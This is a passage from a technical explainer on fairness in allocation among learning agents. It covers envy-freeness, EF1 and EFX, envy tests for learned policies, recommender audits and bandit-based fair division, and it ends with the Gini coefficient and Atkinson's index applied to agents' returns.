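E must get item 3, because all the other items together are worth only 5 to E. F then needs items worth at least 5 to avoid envying E, so F must get both item 2 and item 6. That leaves D with at most items 1, 4 and 5. D values these at 4 and F's items at 5, so D envies F. No envy-free allocation exists, even though each agent values the whole set at 12.

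### Envy up to one item

Exact envy-freeness can be impossible, so researchers allow a limited amount of envy. An allocation is envy-free up to one item (EF1) if, whenever an agent i envies an agent j, removing some single item from j's bundle would end that envy. The removal is hypothetical and is used only to measure how large the envy is.

With additive values, letting agents take turns picking their favourite remaining item always gives an EF1 allocation. Suppose D picks before E in every round. D never envies E, because D liked its own pick in each round at least as much as the item E picked afterwards. E may envy D, but not once D's first pick is removed, because E liked its own first pick at least as much as D's second, its second at least as much as D's third, and so on.

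Envy-cycle elimination, which Richard Lipton and colleagues introduced in 2004, also works when values are not additive, provided an extra item never lowers the value of a bundle. It hands out items one at a time, always to an agent that nobody envies. If everyone has an envier, some agents must envy each other in a circle, and each of them then takes the bundle it envies. Suppose D, E and F share four job slots in order:

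| Agent | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

1. Nobody has anything yet, so slot 1 can go to D. E and F now envy D.
2. Nobody envies E, so slot 2 goes to E. E still envies D, by 5 to 3, and D now envies E, by 4 to 2.
3. Nobody envies F, so slot 3 goes to F, which is content with 6. But D also envies F, by 3 to 2, and every agent now has an envier.
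4. D and E envy each other, so they swap. D has 4, E has 5, and all envy is gone.
5. Slot 4 can go to anyone, and D takes it. E now values D's bundle at 6 and its own at 5.

E's remaining envy would disappear if slot 4 were removed. The same holds in general because nobody envied the recipient just before an item arrived, so removing that item ends any envy it caused. Swapping preserves the guarantee because the bundles stay the same and no agent ends up with one it values less.

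Combining EF1 with a similar relaxation of equitability is harder. Hosseini and colleagues constructed a case with 113 agents and 341 items where every agent wants exactly 165 of the items and no allocation satisfies both conditions.

### Envy up to any item

EF1 can permit a lot of inequality. Suppose two agents agree that three items are worth 100, 30 and 30. If they take turns picking, the first agent takes the item worth 100, the second takes a 30 and the first gets the last 30, so the split is 130 to 30. This is EF1 because the second agent's envy disappears if we remove the item worth 100.

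Envy-freeness up to any item, or EFX, is stricter because the envy must disappear whichever item we remove from the envied bundle, even the least valuable. The split above fails, because removing the 30 leaves a bundle worth 100 against one worth 30. Giving one agent the 100 and the other both 30s passes, because the more valuable bundle contains only one item, and removing it leaves nothing to envy.

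Whether an EFX allocation always exists became one of the main open questions in fair division after the criterion appeared in 2016. One always exists for two agents, and Chaudhury, Garg and Mehlhorn proved in *EFX Exists for Three Agents* that the same is true for three agents with additive values.

*EFX Need Not Exist* (Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2026) proves, with three agents and eight items, that an EFX allocation does not always exist for general valuations. Two items are red, two are green, two are blue, and the other two are called x and y. Each agent also has one of the three colours. The red agent judges a bundle by the best pair in it, ranking a red item with y first, then a green item with a blue one, then a red item with x. The other agents' preferences follow the same pattern in their own colours. Up to relabelling the colours, these preferences leave only one EFX allocation,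 in which the red agent gets a red item and y, the green agent gets a green item, both blue items and x, and the blue agent gets the remaining red and green items.

Akrami and colleagues then change the values so that the red agent prefers a green item, a blue item and x together to any pair. The red agent now envies the green agent even after we remove a blue item from the green agent's bundle, so the allocation is no longer EFX. Making the same change for every colour creates no new EFX allocation. They first found a counterexample with a program that searches through logical constraints and then built this symmetric one, which a person can check by hand. Such values can arise when items overlap, as when two machines offer the same software and the second adds nothing.

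Akrami and colleagues also proved that an EFX allocation always exists for three agents with seven or fewer items, so the smallest counterexample has eight. If one item can be left unallocated, an EFX allocation always exists for three agents.

The question remains open for four or more agents with additive values. In November, HV (2026) proved the best general guarantee so far in *Complete 0.6477-EFX Allocations in Strongly Polynomial Time*, working with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and confirming the existence theorem in the proof checker Lean. Under this guarantee, some allocation gives every agent a bundle it values at least about 65% as much as any other agent's bundle with any one item removed, up from about 62% previously. In the split of 130 to 30, the second agent has only 30% by this measure.

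For chores, which are items agents would rather not receive, He and Tao (2026) settled the additive case in *EFX for Additive Chores* by showing that an EFX allocation can fail to exist for every number of agents from four up. Epoch AI, in its entry on the unsolved problem, *Existence of EFX Allocations*, treats this result as some evidence that counterexamples exist for goods too, but acknowledges that there may be none.

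An auditor can infer more from a failed EF1 check than from a failed EFX check. An EF1 allocation always exists when extra items never make a bundle worse, so the scheduler could have avoided the violation. A violation of EFX may have been unavoidable, at least if the agents' values are not additive, because an EFX allocation may not exist.

### Degrees of envy

Exact envy-freeness is a yes-or-no property, so P and R both fail it and an auditor can't see that R is much closer to passing. Shams and colleagues define pairwise envy as the amount by which agent i values j's bundle above its own, or zero if it doesn't:

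envy(i, j) = max(0, vᵢ(Xⱼ) − vᵢ(Xᵢ)).

An auditor can report the largest of these figures, their sum, or the number of agents with at least one positive figure. The last column of this table gives the largest ratio of an agent's envy to that agent's value for the whole week.

| Policy | Envious agents | Largest envy | Total envy | Largest envy as a share of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 4 | 12 | 19% |
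| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| R | 1 | 2 | 3 | 11% |

All four measures rank the policies the same way here, but they needn't agree. A policy that leaves one agent badly off can have fewer envious agents than one that leaves ten mildly envious. The measures in points also have the scale problem. If the designer doubles A's points, R's largest envy rises from 2 to 4, the same as P's. The share of the week and the number of envious agents don't change, so they are safer to report across agents with different reward functions.

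Shams and colleagues also consider whether other agents support the envy, meaning that they too value the envied bundle more. Under P, A and B both think that C has the worst of the three bundles, so C's envy has unanimous support. Nobody else supports A's envy of B, so B likes A's bundle at least as much as its own, and a swap helps A without hurting B. Shams and colleagues prove that if no envy in an allocation has the support of a second agent, then some envy-free allocation exists. Low support may also mean that the envious agent has misjudged its own bundle, or only that its needs differ from everyone else's, so a scheduler shouldn't treat an agent with unusual jobs as mistaken.

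### Objections

An allocator that throws everything away produces an envy-free allocation, because every bundle is empty and every agent values them all at zero. The proportionality guarantee doesn't apply here, since it requires the allocator to hand out the whole resource. A learned policy that leaves a machine idle could therefore pass an envy-freeness check, so an auditor also needs to measure efficiency.

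Relaxed criteria can also force waste. In an example by Benjamin Plaut and Tim Roughgarden, two agents both value one item at 2. Each of two smaller items is worth 1 to one agent and nothing to the other. Every EFX allocation gives the large item to one agent and both small ones to the other, who therefore gets an item that only the first agent values. An earlier definition of EFX, which ignores items that the envious agent values at zero, avoids this case. *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (Mahabadi, Ramakrishnan and Tarnawski, 2026) shows that EFX and Pareto efficiency can still conflict when every agent values every item. In its example, with four agents and eight items, none of the 65,536 allocations is both EFX and Pareto efficient.

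EF1 is easier to reconcile with efficiency. When values are additive, the allocation that maximizes Nash welfare, the product of the agents' returns, is always both EF1 and Pareto efficient. Without additive values, EF1 can also conflict with efficiency. *Fair Division with Strictly Increasing Valuations* (Teh, 2026) constructs a case with two agents and eight items in which every EF1 allocation is Pareto-dominated, even though both agents always gain from an extra item.

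Another difficulty is that envy-freeness treats all agents as having equal claims. If A's owner paid for half the machine, A could reasonably object to its bundle even if it envied no other agent. Whether that matters depends on what the agents are for. Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2006), in *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, regard the choice of a welfare criterion for software agents as a technical design decision. They contrast agents sharing a satellite that their owners funded jointly, for whom a fair share is important, with agents trading online, which owe each other little.

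The most serious objection for learning agents is that an agent may be free of envy because it expects little. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses the human version, in which people stop wanting what they can't have. A program can lack envy without any such adjustment if it has never tried the better hours and underestimates their value. Suppose A wrongly valued all three bundles under R at 5 points. R would then pass as envy-free, although A would do the same work in the same hours as before. Conversely, overestimating other agents' bundles would create envy where there should be none.

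An auditor can test for both errors by letting A run its jobs on B's hours and recording the reward it earns. This is straightforward for machine time but harder when an agent's reward also depends on what the other agents do.

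## Envy between agents with learned policies

A scheduler gives each agent a bundle of hours, so an auditor can ask whether A would prefer B's bundle. When agents compete directly, as in the grid where four of them want the same square, each agent has only its policy, not an assigned bundle. The auditor then has to decide what A would get in B's place before checking for envy.

Policies also differ from bundles in that A can copy B's policy without taking it away from B. Two agents can both follow the rule "go to the resource and stay there", but they cannot both have the same hour on a machine. A might still get no reward from following the rule.

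### Three tests

An auditor could define envy between A and B in three ways:

1. Compare returns. A envies B if B's return is higher.
2. Let A value B's outcome. A envies B if what B ended up with would be worth more to A, by A's own reward function, than what A ended up with.
3. Put A in B's position. A envies B if A would earn more there.

Comparing returns measures inequality, not envy, but some papers on learned policies call it envy. Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, train policies for decisions such as granting loans and call a policy envy-free if the average benefit to any two groups differs by no more than a chosen limit. Fair division researchers would call this approximate equitability. In the week of machine time, policy P passes this test with a limit of zero and policy Q fails it with any limit below 13, whereas P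 fails the ordinary envy check and Q passes it.

The ordinary envy test uses A's reward function to value B's outcome. In the grid, the auditor would take the record of where B stood at each step and add up the rewards A would have received there. When all agents have the same reward function, this gives the same answer as comparing their returns.

Putting A in B's position can mean two things. In a role swap, A follows B's policy and B follows A's. In a copying test, A follows B's policy and B keeps it too. Write G(x, y) for A's expected return when A follows policy x, B follows policy y and everyone else stays the same. Then A envies B

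- under the role swap if G(π_B, π_A) > G(π_A, π_B);
- under the copying test if G(π_B, π_B) > G(π_A, π_B).

Both versions assume that A can run B's policy, which may not be true if the two have different sensors or abilities.

### The game of Chicken

The versions come apart in Chicken, a standard example in game theory. Suppose two delivery robots meet at a narrow doorway, and each can yield or go. The first number in each cell is A's return and the second is B's:

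| | B yields | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| A goes | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose training has produced a pair of policies in which A always yields and B always goes. The tests then give these results for A:

| Test | A's return now | Compared with | Envy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare returns | 1 | 3 | yes |
| Value B's outcome | 1 | 3 | yes |
| Role swap | 1 | 3 | yes |
| Copy B's policy | 1 | 0 | no |

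Copying fails because B's policy is only worth 3 to B while A yields. If A also goes, both are stuck in the doorway.

The result in the last row holds more generally. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its return by changing only its own policy, a definition that *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives for Markov games. Copying B's policy is one such change, so every equilibrium passes the copying test. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes an equilibrium as a fixed point of simultaneous policy improvement, where no agent finds a better policy against the others. Agents whose training settles at such a point will therefore pass, however unequal their returns are. In the grid, if B reaches the resource first and never leaves, A can copy B's policy and still find the square occupied.

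The copying test is a poor measure of fairness between competing agents, but it is useful alongside the role-swap test. If A would gain from copying B's policy, A's training fell short, and more training might help. If A would gain from swapping roles with B but not from copying B, A has a disadvantage it cannot fix alone.

The copying test also depends on B's policy staying fixed. If A kept going, B would earn 0 by going too and 1 by yielding, so a B that was still learning might eventually yield, and A would then earn 3. An auditor who freezes the other policies measures what A would earn immediately after the switch, which may differ from what it would earn once every agent had adapted.

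Like the ordinary check, none of these versions detects waste. If both robots always go, they earn 0 and neither envies the other under any definition. Each robot going at random half the time is also an equilibrium, because yielding and going then both earn 1.5 on average. The robots block each other in a quarter of their meetings, and there is again no envy between the policies, although both robots would earn more if they always yielded.

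### When other agents' shares matter

The game of Chicken causes trouble because each agent's outcome depends on what the other does, an effect economists call an externality. Ordinary fair division excludes externalities by assuming that each agent cares only about its own bundle. *Tight Asymptotic Bounds for Fair Division With Externalities* (Connor, Narayan et al., 2026) gives the example of firms competing for patents, where a firm may lose when a rival receives one, even if its own share stays the same.

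The usual definition of envy in this setting is a role swap with bundles. An agent envies another if it would prefer the allocation in which the two exchange bundles and everyone else keeps theirs. Aziz, Suksompong and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities*, credit the idea to a 2016 paper by Velez and show that it upsets the relaxed criteria that depend on removing an item. In one of their examples, agent 1 holds items a and b and agent 2 holds item c. Agent 2's values depend on who has each item:

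| Item | Value to agent 2 if agent 1 has it | Value to agent 2 if agent 2 has it |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 4 |
| b | 2 | 1 |
| c | 3 | 2 |

Agent 2 now gets 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 and would get 4 + 1 + 3 = 8 after a swap, so its envy is 3. Removing b from agent 1's bundle raises the envy to 4, because agent 2 prefers agent 1 to have b. Without externalities, removing something good from the envied bundle cannot increase envy.

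With externalities, an allocation that is envy-free up to one item (EF1) may not exist, even if every value is 0 or 1. Connor and colleagues showed that, with n agents, removing on the order of √n items is always enough to eliminate envy and sometimes necessary. A failed EF1 check may therefore have been unavoidable when agents affect each other, unlike with ordinary goods.

### Auditing a recommender

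The complications disappear when one agent's policy has no effect on another's return. The role swap and the copying test then give the same answer, and an auditor can run the copying test on a live system. *Online Certification of Preference-Based Fairness for Personalized Recommender Systems* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2022) does this for services that recommend music or films. Each user has a personal recommendation policy, and any number of users can receive the same song. A user envies another if they would prefer the other's recommendations to their own by more than a small margin ε.

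The records show only how users reacted to their own recommendations, so the auditor has to experiment. Do and colleagues treat the experiment as a multi-armed bandit, the standard model of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards, called arms. For one user, each arm is somebody else's recommendation policy, and the user's own policy is the baseline. The procedure is:

1. Pick another user's policy that is still under consideration.
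2. Show the audited user either what that policy would recommend in the current context or their normal recommendation, and record the reaction.
3. Update a confidence interval for the average reward of each policy.
4. Drop any policy that is almost certainly no better than the baseline plus ε.
5. Stop and declare envy if some policy is almost certainly better than the baseline. Stop and declare no envy once every policy has gone.

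Experiments could annoy the user, so the auditor limits the loss in expected reward. If the limit is 10%, the user's average expected reward must stay at or above 90% of the baseline throughout the audit. Before each experiment, the program cautiously estimates whether the limit would still hold afterwards. If not, it shows the normal recommendation. Do and colleagues prove that, with a probability the auditor chooses in advance, the verdict is correct and the loss stays within the limit.

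Comparing every user with every other would take too long on a large service. A faster audit compares a random sample of users with a random sample of other users' policies. For example, sampling 41 users and 75 policies for each is enough to certify, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of users envy no more than 10% of the other policies, whether the service has two thousand users or a hundred million.

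Do and colleagues tested the audit on simulated recommenders built from Last.fm listening records and MovieLens film ratings. A statistical model filled in the missing preferences, so the experiments test the procedure and don't show how much envy real users have. When a user had envy, the audit raised that user's average reward by finding better recommendations; otherwise, it lowered the reward slightly. In smaller tests, a moderate limit on losses often shortened the audit, because the program showed more normal recommendations and so got a more precise estimate of the baseline used in every comparison.

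In the same study, envy depended on how rich the recommender's model of taste was. A very simple model gave everyone the same popular items, and there was no envy. A somewhat richer model personalised the recommendations badly, and envy appeared. Envy fell again as the model became good enough to capture what people liked.

Another experiment tested recommenders trained to give all users equal satisfaction, which is the goal implied by comparing agents' returns. On the Last.fm data, this cut total satisfaction by 10% and left 61% of users envying someone by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving each user the best recommendations for them produced no envy. Nothing is scarce in this setting, but a scheduler can't give every agent the best hours.

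### Teaching policies with bonuses and penalties

An agent can also envy another's rewards. In policy teaching, a teacher changes several agents' rewards until they follow a target policy. For example, a language app might give students credits for practising their weakest skill. Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Envy-free Policy Teaching to Multiple Agents*, point out that a student who already likes the exercise needs no bonus and may resent a classmate who gets one. Their agents each act in a separate copy of the same Markov decision process, which is a Markov game with one agent, so again they don't affect each other.

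They define envy-freeness at three levels of strictness. Weak envy-freeness means that no agent would earn more under another's bonuses and penalties while following the target policy. Envy-freeness means that this holds even if the agent switches to whatever policy earns the most under the other's bonuses and penalties. Strong envy-freeness requires identical bonuses and penalties for everyone.

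Even the strong version is always possible if the teacher can use penalties. The teacher can punish every departure from the target heavily enough to deter every agent, and apply the same punishment to all. With bonuses alone, even the weak version can be impossible. Gan and colleagues show this with two agents that differ only in patience, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. The target action keeps an agent in place in state X and ends the episode in state Y. The alternative action earns 1 point and moves the agent to the other state.

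Suppose the teacher pays the patient agent x₁ for each target action in X and y₁ for the one in Y, and pays the impatient agent x₂ and y₂. The repeated bonus is worth 10x₁ to the patient agent and 2x₂ to the impatient one. If each prefers its own terms, the patient agent must get the larger repeated bonus, so x₁ ≥ x₂, and the impatient agent the larger final one, so y₂ ≥ y₁. To make the patient agent end the episode in Y, y₁ must exceed 1 + 9x₁. To keep the impatient agent in X, y₂ must be below 4x₂ − 2. Together these give

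9x₁ + 1 < y₁ ≤ y₂ < 4x₂ − 2 ≤ 4x₁ − 2,

which holds only if x₁ is negative, and a negative bonus is a penalty. If the agents share a discount factor, the problem goes away and a bonus scheme with identical terms always exists.

Gan and colleagues also bound how much envy-freeness adds to the teacher's cost. The bound grows at most linearly with the number of agents and the size of the environment, and at most quadratically with 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The value of 1/(1 − γ) is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

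### Learning valuations while allocating

Do's auditor checks policies that already exist. An allocator that doesn't yet know what anyone values has to learn the valuations while avoiding envy. *Honor Among Bandits* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2024) uses the example of a food bank that sends each donation to one of several pantries as soon as it arrives. Donations come in a few types. The food bank learns how useful an item was to a pantry only after sending it there, and never learns how useful it would have been elsewhere.

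For each type k, the allocator chooses the probability X_ik that pantry i gets the next item. If μ_ik is the average value of type k to pantry i, the allocation must satisfy

Σₖ X_ik · μ_ik ≥ Σₖ X_jk · μ_ik for every pair of pantries i and j

at every step. In other words, each pantry must value its own chances at least as much as any other pantry's. If a pantry values tinned food at 0.8 and fresh food at 0.2, a 70% chance of the tins and a 30% chance of the fresh food are worth 0.62 to it, and a rival pantry with the opposite chances has something worth 0.38.

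The allocator doesn't know μ, so it can't check the constraint at first. The algorithm therefore starts by giving everyone equal chances, which satisfies the constraint whatever the values are. It uses the results to estimate the values, then commits to an allocation with a high total that meets the constraint with high probability. Its regret is the total value lost compared with the best allocation that satisfies the constraint and uses the true values. This regret grows roughly as T^(2/3) over T items, so the average loss per item halves each time the number of items grows eightfold. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate.

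The guarantee holds in expectation, so one pantry can still receive better items by chance. Procaccia and colleagues show that when values are unknown in advance, no algorithm can reliably keep the envy over the items actually received below about √T.

Proportionality is easier to learn than envy-freeness. *Improved Regret Bounds for Online Fair Division with Bandit Learning* (Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) reduces the regret for proportionality to about √T, assuming that each recipient's average values add up to 1. The loss per item therefore halves each time the number of items, T, quadruples. The bound also includes a factor of n⁵m³ for n recipients and m item types, which is 6,561 for three of each, so the advantage may take a very long time to appear.

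The T^(2/3) rate for envy-freeness still holds with these normalised values. The proof uses two sets of values that differ by only about T^(−1/3) in two entries. Telling them apart takes on the order of T^(2/3) trials, and an allocator that runs fewer will either lose value or violate the envy-freeness constraint in one of the two cases.

*Active Learning for Fair and Stable Online Allocations* (2024) minimizes the largest envy between any two agents instead of imposing a constraint. Its allocator collects feedback from two agents at each step because it needs both responses to compare them.

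### Envy from arrival order

Agents with identical preferences can also end up with unequal returns because some of them do the exploring. In *Envious Explore and Exploit* (Ben-Porat, Ganfi and Markovetzki, 2025), a system such as a navigation app serves the same users one after another in every round, and each option's reward stays fixed within a round. Later users therefore benefit from what earlier users find out about the options.

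Suppose there are two users and two routes, each with a random quality between 0 and 1 that changes every round. An app sends the first user down route 1. If its quality is at least 1/2, the app sends the second user the same way, and otherwise it sends them down route 2. The first user gets 1/2 on average and the second gets 5/8, so the second user gets 1/8 more per round. Ben-Porat and colleagues measure envy as the largest gap in total reward between users. This measure compares returns, which is a fair test of envy here because all users value the rewards alike.

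If the same user always goes first, the expected gap after 10,000 rounds is 1,250 points. If the order is random in every round, neither user has an advantage on average, but the gap still drifts like a random walk. It is typically about 29 points after 10,000 rounds and 289 after a million. For almost any reasonable algorithm, the gap grows at this √T rate, where T is the number of rounds.

The app can stop the gap from growing without changing how it picks routes, by nudging whoever is ahead to arrive earlier. If that user then arrives first at least three times out of four, the expected gap in this example never exceeds about 70 points, however many rounds there are. Allocation logs from a learning system should include the order in which it served people, because a policy that ignores users' identities can still favour those who usually arrive late.

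### Preferences that a designer wrote

Every test so far takes the reward functions as given, but the designer writes them. Rescaling A's rewards doesn't change whom A envies, but other edits can. Policy R passed as envy-free when A wrongly valued all three bundles at 5 points, and the designer can deliberately get the same result by capping A's reward at 5 points a week.

The penalties that Gan and colleagues describe work in a similar way. In the example with states X and Y, an agent that always takes the other action earns 1 point at every step, which is worth 10 to the patient agent and 2 to the impatient one. The teacher's penalties make both agents follow the target policy, which earns them nothing. Neither agent envies the other, because the same threat applies to both.

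Philosophers call the human version adaptive preferences. Elster's *Sour Grapes*, which is about such preferences, is named after the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox no longer has a complaint, and Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of justice if those wants have shrunk to fit what is available. Amartya Sen raised a similar worry about people in lasting poverty, who may learn to want little. Others reply that outsiders who discount what people say they want can end up overruling them.

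A different reply for learning agents is that A had no preferences before the designer wrote its reward function, whereas the fox wanted the grapes before he gave up on them. The designer has therefore not suppressed any preference, and on this view giving A an undemanding task does not wrong it.

That may well be right about A, but if the designer can remove A's envy by editing a formula, its absence is weak evidence that the allocation is fair. The reply also leaves out the people A works for. If A runs jobs for a research group, the group would still get more done in B's hours, whatever A's reward function rewards. An auditor can instead ask the group what each bundle is worth and run the test on those values.

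Recommender users are closer to Elster's fox, because they have tastes of their own and the system may change them. Do and colleagues assume that preferences stay fixed during the audit, which is reasonable if it lasts days or weeks. But someone who has heard little except one kind of music for years may come to prefer it to everyone else's recommendations, and the audit would then find no envy.

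## The Gini coefficient

Unlike an envy check, the Gini coefficient requires only the return vector. It is based on the average gap between pairs of values, a measure that the statistician Corrado Gini introduced in 1912 and soon applied to incomes. Economists still use the coefficient mostly for incomes, and researchers who train agents apply the same formula to returns.

### Two definitions

The Gini coefficient is the average absolute difference between all pairs of returns, divided by twice the mean. For n agents with returns x₁ to xₙ and mean x̄,

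G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n² · x̄).

The double sum runs over n² pairs, so it counts every gap twice and includes a zero for each agent paired with itself. *Improving Multi-agent Coordination by Learning to Estimate Contention* (Danassis, Wiedemair and Faltings, 2021) uses this version for agents that learn to allocate resources without communicating.

Under policy Q the returns are 7, 9 and 20, so the gaps are 2, 11 and 13. The double sum counts each gap twice, which gives 52. Dividing by the nine pairs gives an average of 5.78, and dividing that by twice the mean, 24, gives a Gini coefficient of 0.241. R's gaps of 10, 1 and 11 give a coefficient of 0.204. P's coefficient is 0 because all its returns are equal.

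The other definition uses the Lorenz curve, named after the economist Max Lorenz. Line the agents up from the lowest return to the highest, and plot what share of the total the poorest agent holds, then the poorest two, and so on:

| Share of the total return | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest agent | 33.3% | 19.4% | 13.9% |
| Poorest two | 66.7% | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 100% |

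P's curve is a straight diagonal, and the other two lie below it. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the area of the triangle under the diagonal, which is 0.5. The areas under Q's and R's curves are 0.380 and 0.398, which again gives coefficients of 0.24 and 0.20. In *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, Dalton (1920) called this agreement between the average gap and the area a "remarkable relation" and thought that Gini had been the first to prove it.

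### Four properties

Each of these properties takes one line to test on Q:

- The coefficient is anonymous. If A and C swap returns, it is still 0.241.
- It falls after any Pigou-Dalton transfer, which moves return from a better-off to a worse-off agent without overshooting equality. If one point moves from C to A, the returns are (8, 9, 19) and the coefficient is 0.204.
- A common rescaling has no effect. Doubling every return gives (14, 18, 40) and still 0.241.
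- The level of the returns has no effect either. Both (6, 6, 6) and (600, 600, 600) give 0.

Anonymity means that the coefficient can't tell an auditor which agent lost out.

Some plausible measures of inequality fail the transfer test. In *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, Schwartz and Winship imagine nine people with one dollar each and a tenth with a million. If the tenth gives half the money to one of the others, the standard deviation of the logarithm of income rises from 1.8 to 2.28, although the gift made incomes more equal. An auditor who takes logarithms of returns to reduce the influence of a few very large values could have the same problem.

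The rescaling has to be the same for all agents. If the designer doubles only A's points, P's returns become (12, 6, 6) and its coefficient rises from 0 to 0.167. Q's falls to 0.171, so the two policies look about equally unequal.

Dalton would not have accepted the rescaling property for real incomes. He thought that inequality matters because it wastes potential welfare, and that if everybody's income doubled, the waste would become a smaller part of the whole. He made an exception for changes of unit, since counting incomes in shillings instead of pounds makes nobody better off. With learning agents, the Gini coefficient stays the same both when a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, which only changes the unit, and when a scheduler lets every agent finish twice as many jobs, which is a real change.

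The last property is the most dangerous in an audit. Moving from P to Q raises all three returns but also raises the Gini coefficient from 0 to 0.241, so an operator who looked only at the coefficient would keep P.

### When Lorenz curves cross

R is more equal than Q by the Gini coefficient, but their Lorenz curves cross. The poorest agent has a larger share under Q, while the poorest two together have a larger share under R. Pigou-Dalton transfers alone can't turn one policy's returns into the other's, because B's gain under R comes partly from C, who has more than B, and partly from A, who has less.

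Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, assumed that an extra point does more good the less its recipient already has. Many formulas fit this assumption, and they differ in how quickly the benefit shrinks. He showed that for two distributions with the same total, all these formulas agree on which is better if the Lorenz curves don't cross, and some disagree if they do. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990), in *Inequality and Welfare in Market Economies*, also credit Serge-Christophe Kolm, who published on the same relationship in 1969.

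Atkinson also proposed an index with an adjustable parameter e, which plays the same role as α in α-fairness. The index is

1 − M/x̄, where M = (average of xᵢ^(1−e))^(1/(1−e)),

and M is the geometric mean when e = 1. M is the return that would be just as good as the actual distribution if every agent received it. At e = 1 the index is 10% for Q, so an equal division could do as well as Q with 10% less in total.

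| e | Q | R | More equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.65% | 2.59% | R |
| 1 | 10.0% | 11.4% | Q |
| 2 | 17.8% | 24.1% | Q |
| no limit | 41.7% | 58.3% | Q |

The result reverses between 0.35 and 0.4. The bottom row depends only on the poorest agent's return relative to the mean, so it ranks policies with the same total return in the same order as max-min fairness does.

Lorenz curves often cross in real data. Schwartz and Winship compared the income distributions of twelve countries around 1950 and found crossings in 50 of the 66 pairs. By Atkinson's index, the United States was more equal than India for values of e below about 1.75, and India was more equal above that. For e between 0.55 and 0.95, the Gini and Atkinson rankings of the twelve countries never differed on more than two pairs. This close agreement does not hold in general, because Q is more equal than R by Atkinson's index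 over that whole range.

The two measures differ because the effect of a transfer on the Gini coefficient depends on the agents' ranks, not on how far apart their allocations are. Under Q, C has 11 points more than B, and B has 2 more than A. Moving one point from C to B lowers the coefficient to 0.222, and so does moving one from B to A. Atkinson's index gives more weight to transfers near the bottom.

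With three agents, the three pairwise gaps always add up to twice the gap between the best-off and the worst-off, so for a given total the Gini coefficient depends only on that gap. Printing the Lorenz shares next to the coefficient is safer because it shows any crossing of the Lorenz curves, and it takes one extra row per agent.

### Rewards without a natural zero

Unlike an income of zero, which means that a person received no money, a return of zero often has no particular meaning, because the designer chose the zero point. If every agent in Q got 10 extra points, the returns would be (17, 19, 30). The gaps between agents would stay the same, but the mean would rise from 12 to 22 and the coefficient would fall from 0.241 to 0.131.

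Giving every agent the same small bonus at each step need not change what the agents do. In an episode with a fixed number of steps, the bonus adds the same amount to each agent's return under every joint policy, so the best policy stays the best. If an agent's actions can end the episode early, the bonus does matter, because it rewards agents for keeping the episode going.

Adding the same bonus to every return can reverse which of two policies has the higher coefficient. A policy with returns (1, 1, 4) has a coefficient of 0.333, so it is more unequal than Q. If every return under both policies rises by 10 points, its coefficient becomes 0.056 and Q's becomes 0.131, so Q is more unequal.

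No useful inequality measure, including the Gini coefficient, stays the same both when everyone gains the same amount and when everyone gains the same percentage. Dalton examined seven measures and found that the relative ones, which divide by the mean, fall after the first change, while the absolute ones rise after the second. With two agents, subtracting the lower return from both and then dividing by the gap turns any unequal pair into (0, 1), so a measure that neither step affected would give (10, 11) and (10, 1,000) the same score.

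An auditor can avoid the problem by measuring something with a true zero, such as hours of machine time or finished jobs. The auditor can also subtract what each agent would earn with no share of the resource, if that figure is available.

Negative returns cause worse problems, and they are common because designers often use penalties for delays or collisions. The returns (−4, 3, 4) have a mean of 1 and a coefficient of 1.78, although the coefficient is supposed to be at most 1. The Lorenz curve first falls below the horizontal axis, so the area between it and the diagonal is larger than the whole triangle. The coefficient is undefined when the mean is zero and negative when the mean is negative. For example, the returns (−4, −3, 4) have a coefficient of −1.78, so an auditor who sorted policies by Gini coefficient, lowest first, would put the policy with these returns at the top. When all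 the returns are penalties, such as waiting times, the auditor can reverse their signs before computing the coefficient.

### Team size

With non-negative returns, the maximum coefficient for n agents is (n − 1)/n, reached when one agent has everything. This is 0.5 for two agents, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. A value of 0.5 therefore means that one agent has everything in a team of two, but in a team of ten it could mean that five agents share everything equally and the other five get nothing.

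The usual correction is to multiply by n/(n − 1), which makes a monopoly score 1 in a team of any size. This is equivalent to leaving out the pairs that match an agent with itself. The corrected values are 0.361 for Q and 0.306 for R. The correction can't change the order of policies for the same team, but published figures from teams of different sizes are comparable only if they all include it.

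Schwartz and Winship argue against treating every monopoly as equally unequal, because one person having everything seems to them far more unequal in a group of a thousand than in a group of five. They also want a measure to give the same value for a population and for two copies of it combined, as Dalton required. Of the two coefficients, only the raw one does this. If each agent in Q had a twin with the same return, the raw value would stay at 0.241, but the corrected value would drop from 0.361 to 0.289.

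Their remaining argument is that the maximum hardly varies between large populations, which is true of countries. But it ranges from 0.5 to 0.9 for the teams of two to ten agents in the Honey-Jar Game, so the correction is worth making there, provided the report mentions it.

### Jain's index and the coefficient of variation

Two other measures of spread often appear in papers on learning agents. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the returns divided by their mean. Jain's index, which Wang and Xie used to score episodes, comes from computer networks, and Mendez and Kampik (2025), in *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness*, set it out next to the Gini coefficient:

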